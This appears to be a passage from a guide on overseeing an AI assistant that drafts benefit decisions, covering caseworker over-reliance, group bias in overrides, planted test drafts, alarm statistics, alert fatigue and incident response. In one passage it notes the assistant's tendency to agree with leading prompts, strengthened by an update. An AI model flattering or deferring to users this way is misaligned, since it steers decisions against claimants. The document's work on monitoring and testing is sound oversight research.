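That is plausible, but the logs don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments. Of the interruptions that Anthropic classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data also compare people at different stages, and those who reach 750 sessions are probably the ones the tool works well for, since users who trusted it and regretted doing so may have left.

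### When less checking is justified

Users may check less because the assistant has improved. Anthropic reports that in its internal use, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) finds that experienced users are more likely to get successful responses, so their greater trust may partly reflect their own skill. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deferring to an AI isn't harmful in itself.

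The objection is partly right. Suppose a full check takes a caseworker six minutes and finds 80% of errors. At an error rate of 4%, each check prevents 0.032 errors on average, so checking is worthwhile if an error causes more than 6/0.032 ≈ 188 minutes of extra work or equivalent harm. At an error rate of 1%, the threshold rises to 750 minutes, or 12½ hours. A better assistant therefore makes it reasonable to stop checking small payments, but a six-minute check is still justified when a wrong refusal could leave someone without a home.

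The over-reliance rate can rise while results improve. If 4% of the assistant's 20,000 weekly drafts contain errors and caseworkers miss half of those errors, the agency issues 400 wrong decisions a week. If the error rate falls to 1% and caseworkers miss 90% of the errors, it issues only 180. The agency should therefore report the number of missed errors next to the over-reliance rate.

Caseworkers who check less because the assistant is good may keep checking less after it gets worse. If the error rate jumps to 6% and they still miss 90% of the errors, wrong decisions rise from 180 to 1,080 a week. With the old level of checking, there would have been 600. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more did better when its answers were correct and worse when they were wrong. People more familiar with the topic also did worse when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers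 took this as a sign that some participants agreed with the chatbot whether or not it was right.

Caseworkers' trust in the assistant is easier to defend if it varies with the assistant's quality. The agency's assistant is much less reliable on claims from the self-employed. If caseworkers miss 25% of the errors in those claims and 60% of the errors in claims from employees, they are putting their effort where it finds the most errors. If they miss half in both, they either don't know where the assistant is weak or don't act on it. It is equally useful to compare the share of errors they catch before and after a bad update. Caseworkers whose trust depends on quality should start to catch a larger share within a few weeks, and planted drafts would show whether they do.

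## Finding unequal treatment and one-sided questioning

Caseworkers may check some claims more closely than others because they know where the assistant is weak, because they are reacting to who the claimant is, or because they are looking for support for a decision they have already made. The logs contain evidence of the last two, but the obvious measures are easy to misread.

### Comparing overrides between groups

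The agency should count overrides of drafted refusals separately from overrides of drafted grants, because overturning a refusal helps the claimant and overturning a grant hurts them. If it combines the two, two groups could have the same override rate even if caseworkers overturn refusals for one group and grants for the other.

Suppose caseworkers override 9% of the drafted refusals for claimants with familiar names but only 6% for claimants with foreign names. To detect a gap of that size with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the agency needs this many drafted refusals from each group:

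n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.09 × 0.91)/0.03² ≈ 1,200.

If the assistant drafts 6,000 refusals a week, a tenth of them for claimants with foreign names, the agency has enough data to test for a gap in two weeks. After three months, even a gap of 0.6 points would be statistically significant. The agency can therefore find a gap easily, but will have more trouble explaining it.

The two groups may bring different kinds of claims. In the table, caseworkers override far more refusals in complicated claims than in simple ones, and claimants with familiar names have more of the complicated ones. The last two columns show two situations that would both produce an overall rate of 9%.

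| Drafted refusals overridden | Foreign names | Familiar names, situation 1 | Familiar names, situation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 64 of 1,600 (4%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| Complicated claims | 56 of 400 (14%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 156 of 1,200 (13%) |
| All claims | 120 of 2,000 (6%) | 180 of 2,000 (9%) | 180 of 2,000 (9%) |

When the agency compares similar claims, the gap disappears in situation 1 and reverses in situation 2. In situation 2, if claimants with familiar names had the same mix of claims as those with foreign names, their override rate would be 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 13% = 5%, against 6% for foreign names. With numbers this small, the reversed gap could be due to chance, but the original gap is clearly no evidence that caseworkers neglect claimants with foreign names.

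The assistant may also make more mistakes about one group. Suppose 8% of the refusals it drafts for people with familiar names are wrong, compared with 4% for people with foreign names. If caseworkers overturn three-quarters of the wrong refusals and 3% of the right ones in both groups, the override rates are 8.8% and 5.9%, even though the caseworkers treat everyone alike.

Equal override rates can be just as misleading. If the error rates were reversed and caseworkers overrode 6% of refusals in each group, including 3% of the correct ones, they would catch 78% of the wrong refusals for familiar names but only about 40% for foreign names.

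Missing outcomes can also distort comparisons between groups. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains how outcomes go missing in bail decisions. If a judge releases a defendant who then fails to appear for trial, the mistake is visible, but if the judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have appeared. Similarly, the agency usually discovers a wrong refusal only if the claimant appeals. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 100 claimants with familiar names and 100 with foreign names, and 20 of the first group appeal successfully but only 10 of the second do. Counting only successful appeals would make it look as if caseworkers made half as many mistakes about claimants with foreign names.

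### Planted claims with different names

Grading a random sample avoids the problem with appeals and lets the agency compare how often caseworkers accept wrong drafts in each group. But the sample contains too few wrong drafts for small groups, as it does for individual caseworkers. Detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 50% and 65% takes about 170 wrong drafts per group, and the weekly sample would need about four years to supply that many for claimants with foreign names.

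Planted drafts are much faster. The software can show caseworkers the same faulty refusal, randomly assigning the claimant a familiar name or a foreign one. Because only the name differs, neither case mix nor the assistant's errors can explain a gap. With 100 planted drafts a week, the agency would have enough in under four weeks.

Employment researchers have long used this design. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment, in which résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names. One weakness is that a name can also suggest social class or age, and caseworkers may be reacting to that.

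### What happened in courts and child protection

The largest studies of real decisions are about risk scores, not language models. They show that human discretion can make a tool's effects more equal or less equal.

In June 2011, a new Kentucky law began to recommend release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges already had access to each defendant's risk level. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) analyses 142,089 cases from before and after the change, using high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, for comparison. The recommendation raised the share who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points among white defendants and 9.4 points among Black defendants. If the recommendation alone had decided bail, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their risk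 scores were higher on average, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the difference in response came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently in the statistical model, the difference between Black and white defendants shrank by 75% and was no longer significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation.

The agency could easily misuse this kind of adjustment. Adjusting for the type of claim removes a difference between the claims themselves. Adjusting for the caseworker or office shows where a gap arises, but people served by a stricter office are still worse off, so the agency should report the gap with and without that adjustment. The Kentucky race comparison deserves some caution because the abstract of Albright's 2025 revision no longer includes it.

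In Virginia, judges received risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no evidence that this changed racial disparities across the state, although they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

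The same judges also departed from the scores by being more lenient with young defendants, who scored as high risk. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, and many people would defend that. If the judges had followed the tool fully, the probability of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. Instead, it rose by four. According to the 2024 published version of the study, the departures suggest that judges had other objectives. A gap in overrides at the agency could likewise reflect a legitimate rule, such as extra care with claimants who have small children, so someone should ask the caseworkers before drawing conclusions.

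Discretion reduced a disparity in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 and workers decide which families to investigate. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compared the workers' decisions with what the tool alone would have done:

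| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Workers investigated fewer children overall, which alone could narrow the gap in percentage points. But the ratio between the two rates also fell, from 1.36 to 1.16. A monitor that checked only for unequal overrides would have flagged workers who were making the outcome more equal.

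These figures replaced an earlier set after the county supplied corrected data, which reduced the number of children in the analysis from 51,750 to 35,697. The gaps hardly changed from the earlier 20 and 9 points, but the tool alone went from being 4.5 points more accurate than the workers to two points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude which is more accurate, so it remains unclear whether the more equal decisions were also better.

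*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied how workers treat wrong scores, using 11,802 reports from a period when a fault in the same tool made it display some scores incorrectly. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The workers evidently used other information to spot many underestimates.

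The researchers found no sign that workers followed the tool's strongest recommendations less often for one race in a way that would add to existing disparities. Investigation rates for those cases also did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. Workers could still see the original records, and they had learned to decide without a score. Caseworkers who have only edited drafts may not do as well.

Only a randomised trial can fully remove differences in case mix. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether child protection teams could consult a similar tool, with a sample of 4,681. Access to the tool reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. It also reduced investigations of Black children with low risk scores, whom teams without the tool had investigated at much higher rates than other children. This second result is less certain because Black children made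 up only 4% of the sample. Before a full launch, the agency could give caseworkers drafts for a random half of claims and compare the final decisions for each group.

### Stereotypes and biased drafts

People may follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which researchers call selective adherence. In one experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction that a teacher would perform badly when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

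A later experiment with 1,345 civil servants found no such pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities used an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the earlier participants were ordinary citizens, and officials may behave differently. If the scandal was the reason, the effect could fade, so a single reassuring test wouldn't be enough.

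With language models, researchers have mostly studied whether people copy the model's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated language models that preferred certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026), which apparently describes the same experiment, adds that people without AI help chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

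This kind of harm does not show up as a difference in override rates between groups. If the assistant wrongly refuses more people with foreign names, but caseworkers accept 90% of drafts in every group, the override rate is 10% for everyone. The agency therefore has to test the assistant separately. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) found such bias in some models, which consistently favoured older and male loan applicants.

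*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to run such a test. The researchers described school students to six models and changed only a label, such as "low-income" or a combination of race and gender. They subtracted the average answer for an unlabelled student from the average for each label. With 243,000 responses and many comparisons, some differences would look significant by chance, so they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one at or below (i/m) × 0.05, where i is its rank and m is the number of comparisons. That result and all those ranked before it count as findings. With 20 comparisons, if only one p-value is small, it has to be 0.0025 or less to count. The agency needs the same correction if it compares overrides for many groups.

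It also has to allow for ordinary variation between runs. In *GPF-LIVENEWS*, Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain fresh news stories to people with 42 different stated identities. Where they had repeated answers for the same identity, they measured how much those answers differed on average and subtracted that from the average difference between identities. If the decision changes in 5% of the agency's test drafts when the name changes, but in 4% when the software resends the same claim, the name accounts for only about one percentage point.

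Haque and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove bias, because a news story may really affect some groups differently. But the savings limit is the same for everyone, so the agency would find it harder to justify any remaining difference.

### When the agency doesn't know who belongs to which group

Many organisations don't hold data on ethnicity, religion or disability, or are allowed to use it only under strict conditions, such as those in Article 4a of the EU's AI Act. Official records also have gaps. In Kentucky, ethnicity was unknown in 26% of cases and only 1.5% of defendants were recorded as Hispanic, so Albright reported no results by ethnicity.

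One alternative is to use a proxy, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did when they used the neighbourhood's poverty rate to look for differences by wealth. Names can serve as a proxy for ethnic origin, but wrong guesses make a real gap look smaller. Suppose the true override rates are 6% and 9%, and one in five people in each labelled group belongs to the other. The agency will then see rates of 6.6% and 8.4%. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.8, and detecting it takes about 3,300 cases per group instead of 1,200. Guessing ethnic origin from names can also create the kind of sensitive data the agency was trying not to hold.

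The agency can start with age and sex, which it probably already records and which European data protection law doesn't treat as special categories. For ethnic origin, it can use planted claims. Because the claimants are invented, the agency can test whether caseworkers and the assistant react to a foreign name without knowing any real person's ethnic origin. But these tests won't show how many real claimants have lost money.

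### Leading prompts and repeated asking

Caseworkers who get the draft they want have no reason to override it. If they ask for "the grounds for refusing this claim" more often when the claimant has a foreign name, override rates can be the same for claimants with and without foreign names, even though those with foreign names are more likely to be refused.

*‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, found that Dutch police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. This suggests that a caseworker who has steered the assistant towards a refusal will probably find the result convincing, although the study wasn't about prompts.

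The assistant's tendency to agree makes it easier to steer, and an update can strengthen that tendency, as happened with GPT-4o. A caseworker can also get the answer they want by chance if they keep asking. If the assistant recommends refusing a borderline claim in 20% of runs, a caseworker who asks up to five times has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of getting at least one recommendation to refuse, even if the assistant ignores all pressure.

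To measure these habits, people can label a random sample of requests with rules like these:

| Label | Rule | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The request favours no outcome | "Is this claimant eligible?" |
| Leading | It names or assumes an outcome | "List the grounds for refusing this claim" |
| Pressure | It disputes the answer without adding a fact or rule | "Look again, this seems too generous" |
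| Correction | It disputes the answer and adds a fact or rule | "The limit has been €16,000 since April" |
| Repeat | It puts the same question again after an answer | The caseworker opens a new conversation about the same claim |

The difference between pressure and correction matters because a careful caseworker will also dispute a bad draft. The software has to link requests by claim number, or it will miss repeats in separate conversations. It should also keep the rejected drafts, because five attempts look like one if only the final draft remains.

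Reviewers learn more from which drafted decisions prompt caseworkers to ask again than from how often they ask again overall. Suppose caseworkers ask again after 12% of drafted grants but only 3% of drafted refusals. They may be looking for refusals, or the drafted grants may contain more errors. Reviewers can check by grading the first draft in each series of requests. If the abandoned first drafts were mostly right, the error rate doesn't explain the pattern.

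Two people won't always agree on the labels. If they each label 30 of 300 requests as leading and agree on 20, Cohen's kappa is only 0.63, and they disagree on half of the 40 requests that either of them called leading. Many disputes will concern timing. "Draft a refusal" is leading if the person asking hasn't yet checked the claim, but it is an ordinary instruction if they have already found that the savings exceed the limit. Labellers should therefore see the file as it stood when the request was made, without the claimant's name or the final decision.

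A model could label all the requests, but its mistakes may depend on the type of claim. If it wrongly labels 2% of neutral housing requests and 8% of neutral disability requests as leading, a disability team's rate of leading requests will appear about six percentage points higher than that of a housing team with the same habits. The agency should measure the model's accuracy for each type of claim before it compares teams.

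Labels describe how caseworkers ask but don't show whether the wording changed the result. To test this, the agency can take 300 leading requests from the log and resend each one twice, once unchanged and once in neutral words, with the same documents and the same version of the assistant. Suppose the recommended decision differs from the logged one in 12 cases with the original wording and in 39 with the neutral wording. Wording then accounts for the additional 27 changes, or about 9% of these requests, and reviewers can grade the affected drafts to see which version was right. If that share jumps after a model update while caseworkers ask leading questions as often as before, the assistant has become more agreeable.

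## Setting alarms and acting on them

An agency that tracks several measures for every office and type of claim will get false alarms often, because each measure it checks can raise one. Suppose that each week it checks the model judge's flag rate and the caseworkers' override rate for five types of claim in four offices, a total of 40 checks. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the agency gets two a week on average. If the checks are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

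The agency could set a one-sided three-sigma limit, which raises an alarm only when a figure is more than three standard errors worse than normal. Forty checks a week would then give about one false alarm every 18 weeks, but real changes would take longer to detect. A decline that shifts a figure by two standard errors crosses the 5% limit in 64% of weeks but the three-sigma limit in only 16%, so the average wait for an alarm rises from about a week and a half to just over six weeks.

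### Limiting the share of false alarms

A team that investigates every alarm may care less about avoiding all false alarms than about how much of its time they take. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) defines the false discovery rate as the expected proportion of detections that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which the agency already needs for comparing many groups of claimants, can limit this rate.

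Suppose the six smallest of a week's 40 p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006, 0.009, 0.012 and 0.08. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 10%, the agency would require a p-value of 0.10/40 = 0.0025 or less, so only the first would count. To keep the false discovery rate below 10%, it would compare the fifth with 5/40 × 0.10 = 0.0125. The fifth is below that threshold, so the first five would all count.

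The limit applies to each week separately, so a week with no real change can still have a 10% chance of a false alarm. If something really changes once a quarter, the agency could have about five weeks a year with only false alarms and four with real ones. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend methods that control the rate across a continuing series of tests. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2023) offers one that works even if the tests depend on each other in unknown ways. This suits the agency because a single vendor update could set off alarms on 20 of its charts on the same day. The team should investigate those alarms as one event.

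### Tests that allow continual looking

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. Testing again after every new observation raises the chance that random variation alone will produce a significant result. Li tested streams of judge scores this way at the 5% level, and 75% of the streams produced a false alarm even though nothing in them had changed. Some drift detectors have a similar weakness. ADWIN, for example, limits false alarms within a single window of data, but they still accumulate as the stream grows, according to *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026).

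Anytime-valid tests let the agency check for a rise in errors after every draft while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. They work like a series of bets. A gambler starts with €1 and bets on each draft that the agency's error rate is higher than 4%. Each error multiplies the gambler's money by 0.06/0.04 = 1.5, and each correct draft multiplies it by 0.94/0.96 ≈ 0.979. If the true rate is 4%, the bets are fair, because the average multiplier is 0.04 × 1.5 + 0.96 × (0.94/0.96) = 1. By Ville's inequality, a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20. The agency can therefore check the total after every draft and raise an alarm at €20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

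If the error rate is 6% from the start, the gambler needs about 660 drafts to reach €20, or just over three weeks of grading. But if the assistant first works normally for ten weeks, the stake typically shrinks to about €0.0003, and the alarm then comes about 12 weeks after the error rate rises. A CUSUM chart is equivalent to the same bet with the stake topped up to €1 whenever it falls lower. It detects late changes faster but lacks the lifetime guarantee. The agency could use CUSUM for everyday monitoring and start a new bet after each model upgrade, when it knows the date of the possible change.

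The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the data. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, studied a test of this family that decided when to update a forecasting system. Its guarantee requires that the order of the observations carry no information, which is rarely true when each observation depends on earlier ones or when the monitor changes the system it measures. They traced the alarms to the stream of scores rather than to how they had built the test. A run of difficult winter claims could cause a similar problem at the agency. Before switching on an alarm, the agency should run it on data from a past period it believes was stable, once in the original order and several times in random order. If only the original order sets it off, the likely cause is seasonal or other patterns over time.

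### Alert fatigue

People who get too many useless alerts stop responding to them. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians overrode a median of 87% of drug interaction warnings, with rates from 49% to 96% across health systems. One academic medical centre introduced a system that produced 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts, and some staff had deliberately switched alarms off.

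People seem to become less attentive when they get too many alerts. In a study of British hospitals cited by *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported being less vigilant and overriding more alerts than those who got fewer than ten. However, the nurses assessed themselves, and the alerts may not be the cause, since busy wards may have both more alerts and more tired nurses.

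*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that clinicians may have good reasons to dismiss an alert, such as a duplicate message or a known exception, so override rates don't directly measure fatigue. A lack of complaints isn't reassuring either. One person interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* felt no fatigue because the alerts were too poor to rely on.

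A monitoring team gets far fewer alerts than a nurse, but each may take hours to investigate. If the agency has one real decline a quarter, 40 checks at the 5% level produce 26 false alarms for that one real decline. At the three-sigma limit, they produce fewer than one. The agency should also give each alarm an owner, interrupt people only for urgent alarms, and loosen or remove charts whose alarms repeatedly turn up no problem. Hospitals have tried similar tiers of urgency, but only in single-site studies.

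### From alarm to decision

Participants in the workshops Rao and colleagues describe said it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. Before the first alarm, the agency should write down what steps to take and who may suspend the assistant. Suppose that on 20 May an alarm goes off because the model judge is flagging more drafts than usual.

An alarm may come from a problem with the measurement, so the team checks whether drafts are missing or counted twice, whether anyone has changed the sampling or the grading instructions, and whether the judge still grades its anchors as before. Li's rule attributes the alarm to the judge if the anchors trigger an alarm before the main monitor does or within a set number of items afterwards, and otherwise to the assistant. When Li made a judge stricter and set that window to 300 items, the rule correctly identified the judge as the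 cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers. But the rule gives only one cause, so if both the judge and the assistant have changed, it will attribute the alarm to the judge and the team may overlook a real decline in the assistant. People should therefore grade fresh drafts whatever the anchors show.

Reviewers grade 700 randomly chosen drafts and find 42 errors, or 6%, so the decline is real. The team then splits the results by version, user group and type of claim:

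| Claims | Drafts graded | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time workers | 70 | 17 | 24% |
| Everyone else | 630 | 25 | 4% |

When 20 groups are each tested at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look bad by luck alone. The team would therefore need a second sample to confirm a weaker pattern, but 17 errors where about three would be normal are not luck. If errors had risen evenly across all groups, the team would suspect something that every draft shares, such as the model or the system prompt.

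Next, the team compares the start of the rise with the record of changes. The charts suggest the rise began around 22 April, give or take two weeks. If the agency and its suppliers make two changes a week, about eight fall within that period, so timing alone proves little. In one of them, the tax authority renamed a column in its database, and earnings have come back empty ever since. The team reruns 50 affected claims with the earnings typed in by hand. If most of the errors disappear, the team has found the cause.

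The team also has to estimate the harm. About 2,000 drafts a week concern part-time workers, so a rise in the error rate from 4% to 24% means 400 more bad drafts each week, give or take about 200. Over four weeks that adds up to 1,600 bad drafts, which would lead to 800 wrong decisions if caseworkers accept half of them. The estimate will help the agency judge whether it must report a serious incident. Because the log contains the tool results, software can list every claim with an empty earnings field, and the agency can correct the wrong decisions as well as count them.

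| Response | When it makes sense | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Watch and grade more drafts | The evidence is weak, or the errors are minor and easy to reverse | Each week of waiting adds about 200 wrong decisions |
| Roll back | The agency's own change fits the timing, and the old version still works | Useless, because the tax authority made the change |
| Restrict use | The errors are concentrated in claims that software can recognise | Caseworkers decide part-time workers' claims without drafts until the repair |
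| Open a full investigation | The harm is serious or the cause is unknown | Needed to correct past decisions and find out why no check caught the empty field |

The team doesn't need to be certain before it acts. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that an alarm like this is real, waiting a week would lead to an average of 60 more wrong decisions. But turning the assistant off is safer only if caseworkers make fewer errors without it. When 24% of these drafts are wrong and caseworkers catch half of the errors, they issue 240 wrong decisions a week. If they make errors in 7% of such claims when they work alone, turning the assistant off would reduce that to 140. If the assistant's error rate had risen only to 10%, they would issue about 100 wrong decisions a week with it, so turning it off would increase the number.

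After the repair, the team restarts the chart but keeps the 4% baseline, so that a slow decline doesn't become the new normal.

### When the problem is how people use the assistant

Rolling back the software won't help if the assistant is as good as before but caseworkers have stopped checking it. The agency can instead change what caseworkers see on the screen, what feedback they get and how much time they have.

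Changes to the interface have the most evidence, though it is mixed. Raees and Papangelis list positive results for second opinions and for cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice. Neither showing the AI's uncertainty nor explaining a recommendation through examples or the features behind it had an effect. Most of these experiments tested novices.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that explanations can even increase over-reliance by increasing trust. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that they help only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For the agency, this favours a short line next to the decision, such as "Savings €12,000; limit €10,000; rule valid until 31 March", over a paragraph of reasoning. A caseworker reading that line in April could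 see that the rule had expired and would not need to open a document.

Correcting a draft should also take as little effort as possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If a caseworker can accept a refusal with one click but has to fill in a new form to grant the claim, the agency should simplify that process before blaming the caseworker for missed corrections.

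More prompts to think don't always improve people's judgment. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, people judged AI-written work most accurately when the screen showed the assumptions behind it. Accuracy was lower when the screen also showed "what if" prompts, and people who saw only those prompts did worse than people who got no help.

Warnings about individual cases look promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. The treatment group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. The gain was 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't show which cue produced it. At the agency, if all three models still applied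 the March savings limit in April, they would give a wrong refusal a green light, and caseworkers might trust the refusal more than they would have without the light.

Feedback on results may not be enough. In the experiment in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people got immediate feedback while an automated aid's reliability changed, but their trust didn't change to match. The agency could instead show each team examples of the errors it missed, such as refusals based on an outdated limit. The experiment didn't test that kind of feedback, so the agency should check whether it works.

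General training doesn't fully solve the problem either. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still scored lower when the advice was wrong. But the trial had no untrained group, so training may have made the drop smaller.

Too heavy a workload can make every other remedy pointless. If a full check takes six minutes, checking 50 drafts takes five hours a week, and a caseworker whose quota leaves no room for that will skip some checks whatever the screen shows. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that research on time pressure is inconclusive. In the British X-ray study by Luis and colleagues, agreement with the AI rose at the trust where junior doctors reviewed images alongside their clinical duties, but stayed level where mostly experienced radiographers had dedicated sessions. Either the difference in workload or the difference in experience could explain this.

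Incentives also affect whether people check an assistant's advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the others used paid online participants with no stake in the result. The survey suggests that participants often had no incentive to review the advice properly. An agency that rewards caseworkers only for the number of decisions they finish gives them no incentive to do so either.

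Punishing individuals would probably make things worse. The agency has too few wrong drafts per person to distinguish carelessness from bad luck, and the cause is often something that affects everyone, such as an unclear screen. Caseworkers could protect themselves by rejecting more drafts. If each rejected five more correct drafts a week, at 20 minutes each, the agency would lose about 670 hours of work a week. Caseworkers who fear punishment also have a reason to hide mistakes that the agency needs to know about. The agency can still deal with deliberate misconduct through its ordinary personnel procedures, using evidence about the specific case.

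### How acting on alarms distorts later data

Acting on a problem can hide it from monitoring. Suppose the assistant's bad drafts rise from 800 to 1,200 a week, and a campaign to encourage checking raises the share that caseworkers catch from half to two-thirds. The office issues 400 wrong decisions a week both before and after. An agency that grades only final decisions would see no change, although the assistant has become much worse and the office now depends on caseworkers staying alert.

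An alarm can also make a useless remedy look effective. If the true error rate stays at 4% and the alarm goes off at 13 or more errors in a weekly sample of 200, the samples that set it off will contain about 14 errors on average. The next week's sample will contain eight on average, even if nobody does anything. A manager who sent out a reminder in between would typically see errors fall by about 40% and might credit the reminder.

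The extra drafts that reviewers grade after an alarm also distort the estimate of the overall error rate, unless the agency weights them as it would in a stratified sample.

Acting on the assistant's advice can also change the outcome used to check it. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses software that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose it marks 100 patients as high-risk, and 40 of them would return without extra care. If doctors give all 100 a follow-up appointment and this prevents half of the returns, only 20 come back. The software's predictions then look right 20% of the time instead of 40%, and a monitor may raise a false alarm because the treatment worked. Feng and colleagues show that this kind of bias can also hide a real decline in performance.

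The opposite can happen at the agency. Suppose the assistant wrongly predicts that a claimant will be unfit for work for a year. The caseworker therefore offers no help finding a job, and the claimant is still out of work a year later. The prediction looks correct, but the caseworker's decision may have kept the claimant out of work.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing for such effects by assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. The number of cases needed in each group is

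N = 3.84 × [2(a<sub>0</sub> + a<sub>1</sub>) − (a<sub>0</sub> + a<sub>1</sub>)²] / [2(a<sub>0</sub> − a<sub>1</sub>)²],

where a<sub>0</sub> and a<sub>1</sub> are the shares with a given outcome after each prediction. Distinguishing 30% from 20% takes 144 cases per group, while distinguishing 5% from 4% takes about 3,300. Even these numbers are optimistic, because at that size an average result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Doubling them gives roughly 80% power.

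The agency could withhold the assistant's prediction from caseworkers in a random share of claims, though it can't ethically give claimants random predictions about their health. When withholding predictions isn't possible, analysts can give more weight to the cases where people didn't follow the advice. If doctors arrange follow-up for 90% of a certain type of patient, analysts would count each patient without it as ten. This works only if the records contain the facts that guided the doctors' choices and some patients of that type don't get follow-up.

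Targets also distort data. Participants in the workshops described by Rao and colleagues raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Suppose the agency knows that 4% of drafts are wrong and tells caseworkers to override 4%. Each caseworker could meet the target by rejecting two of their 50 drafts at random. The agency would then record the expected 800 overrides a week, but only about 32 would be of bad drafts. If it set a minimum reading time of one minute instead, some caseworkers would leave a draft open for a minute without reading it. Reading times and override rates are useful clues, but not if people's bonuses depend on them.

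### Keeping a sample that nobody has influenced

The agency can protect its main measurement by keeping the review of its weekly random sample blind. Reviewers already don't see what the caseworker did. They also shouldn't know which version produced a draft or whether the draft triggered an alarm. Caseworkers shouldn't know which drafts are in the sample. If the reviewers find a wrong decision, the agency corrects it but keeps the original grade in the record.

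This sample shows how often the assistant is wrong, even when caseworkers correct its errors. Removing the effect of advice on later outcomes still requires withholding some drafts at random or adjusting the data.

If engineers keep rewriting the prompt until the assistant passes every probe in a fixed set, the pass rate will measure how well it handles those cases rather than new ones. The agency can keep some probes that the engineers never see and compare pass rates on the hidden and familiar probes. If a repair improves results on the familiar probes but not the hidden ones, it has probably not fixed the underlying fault.

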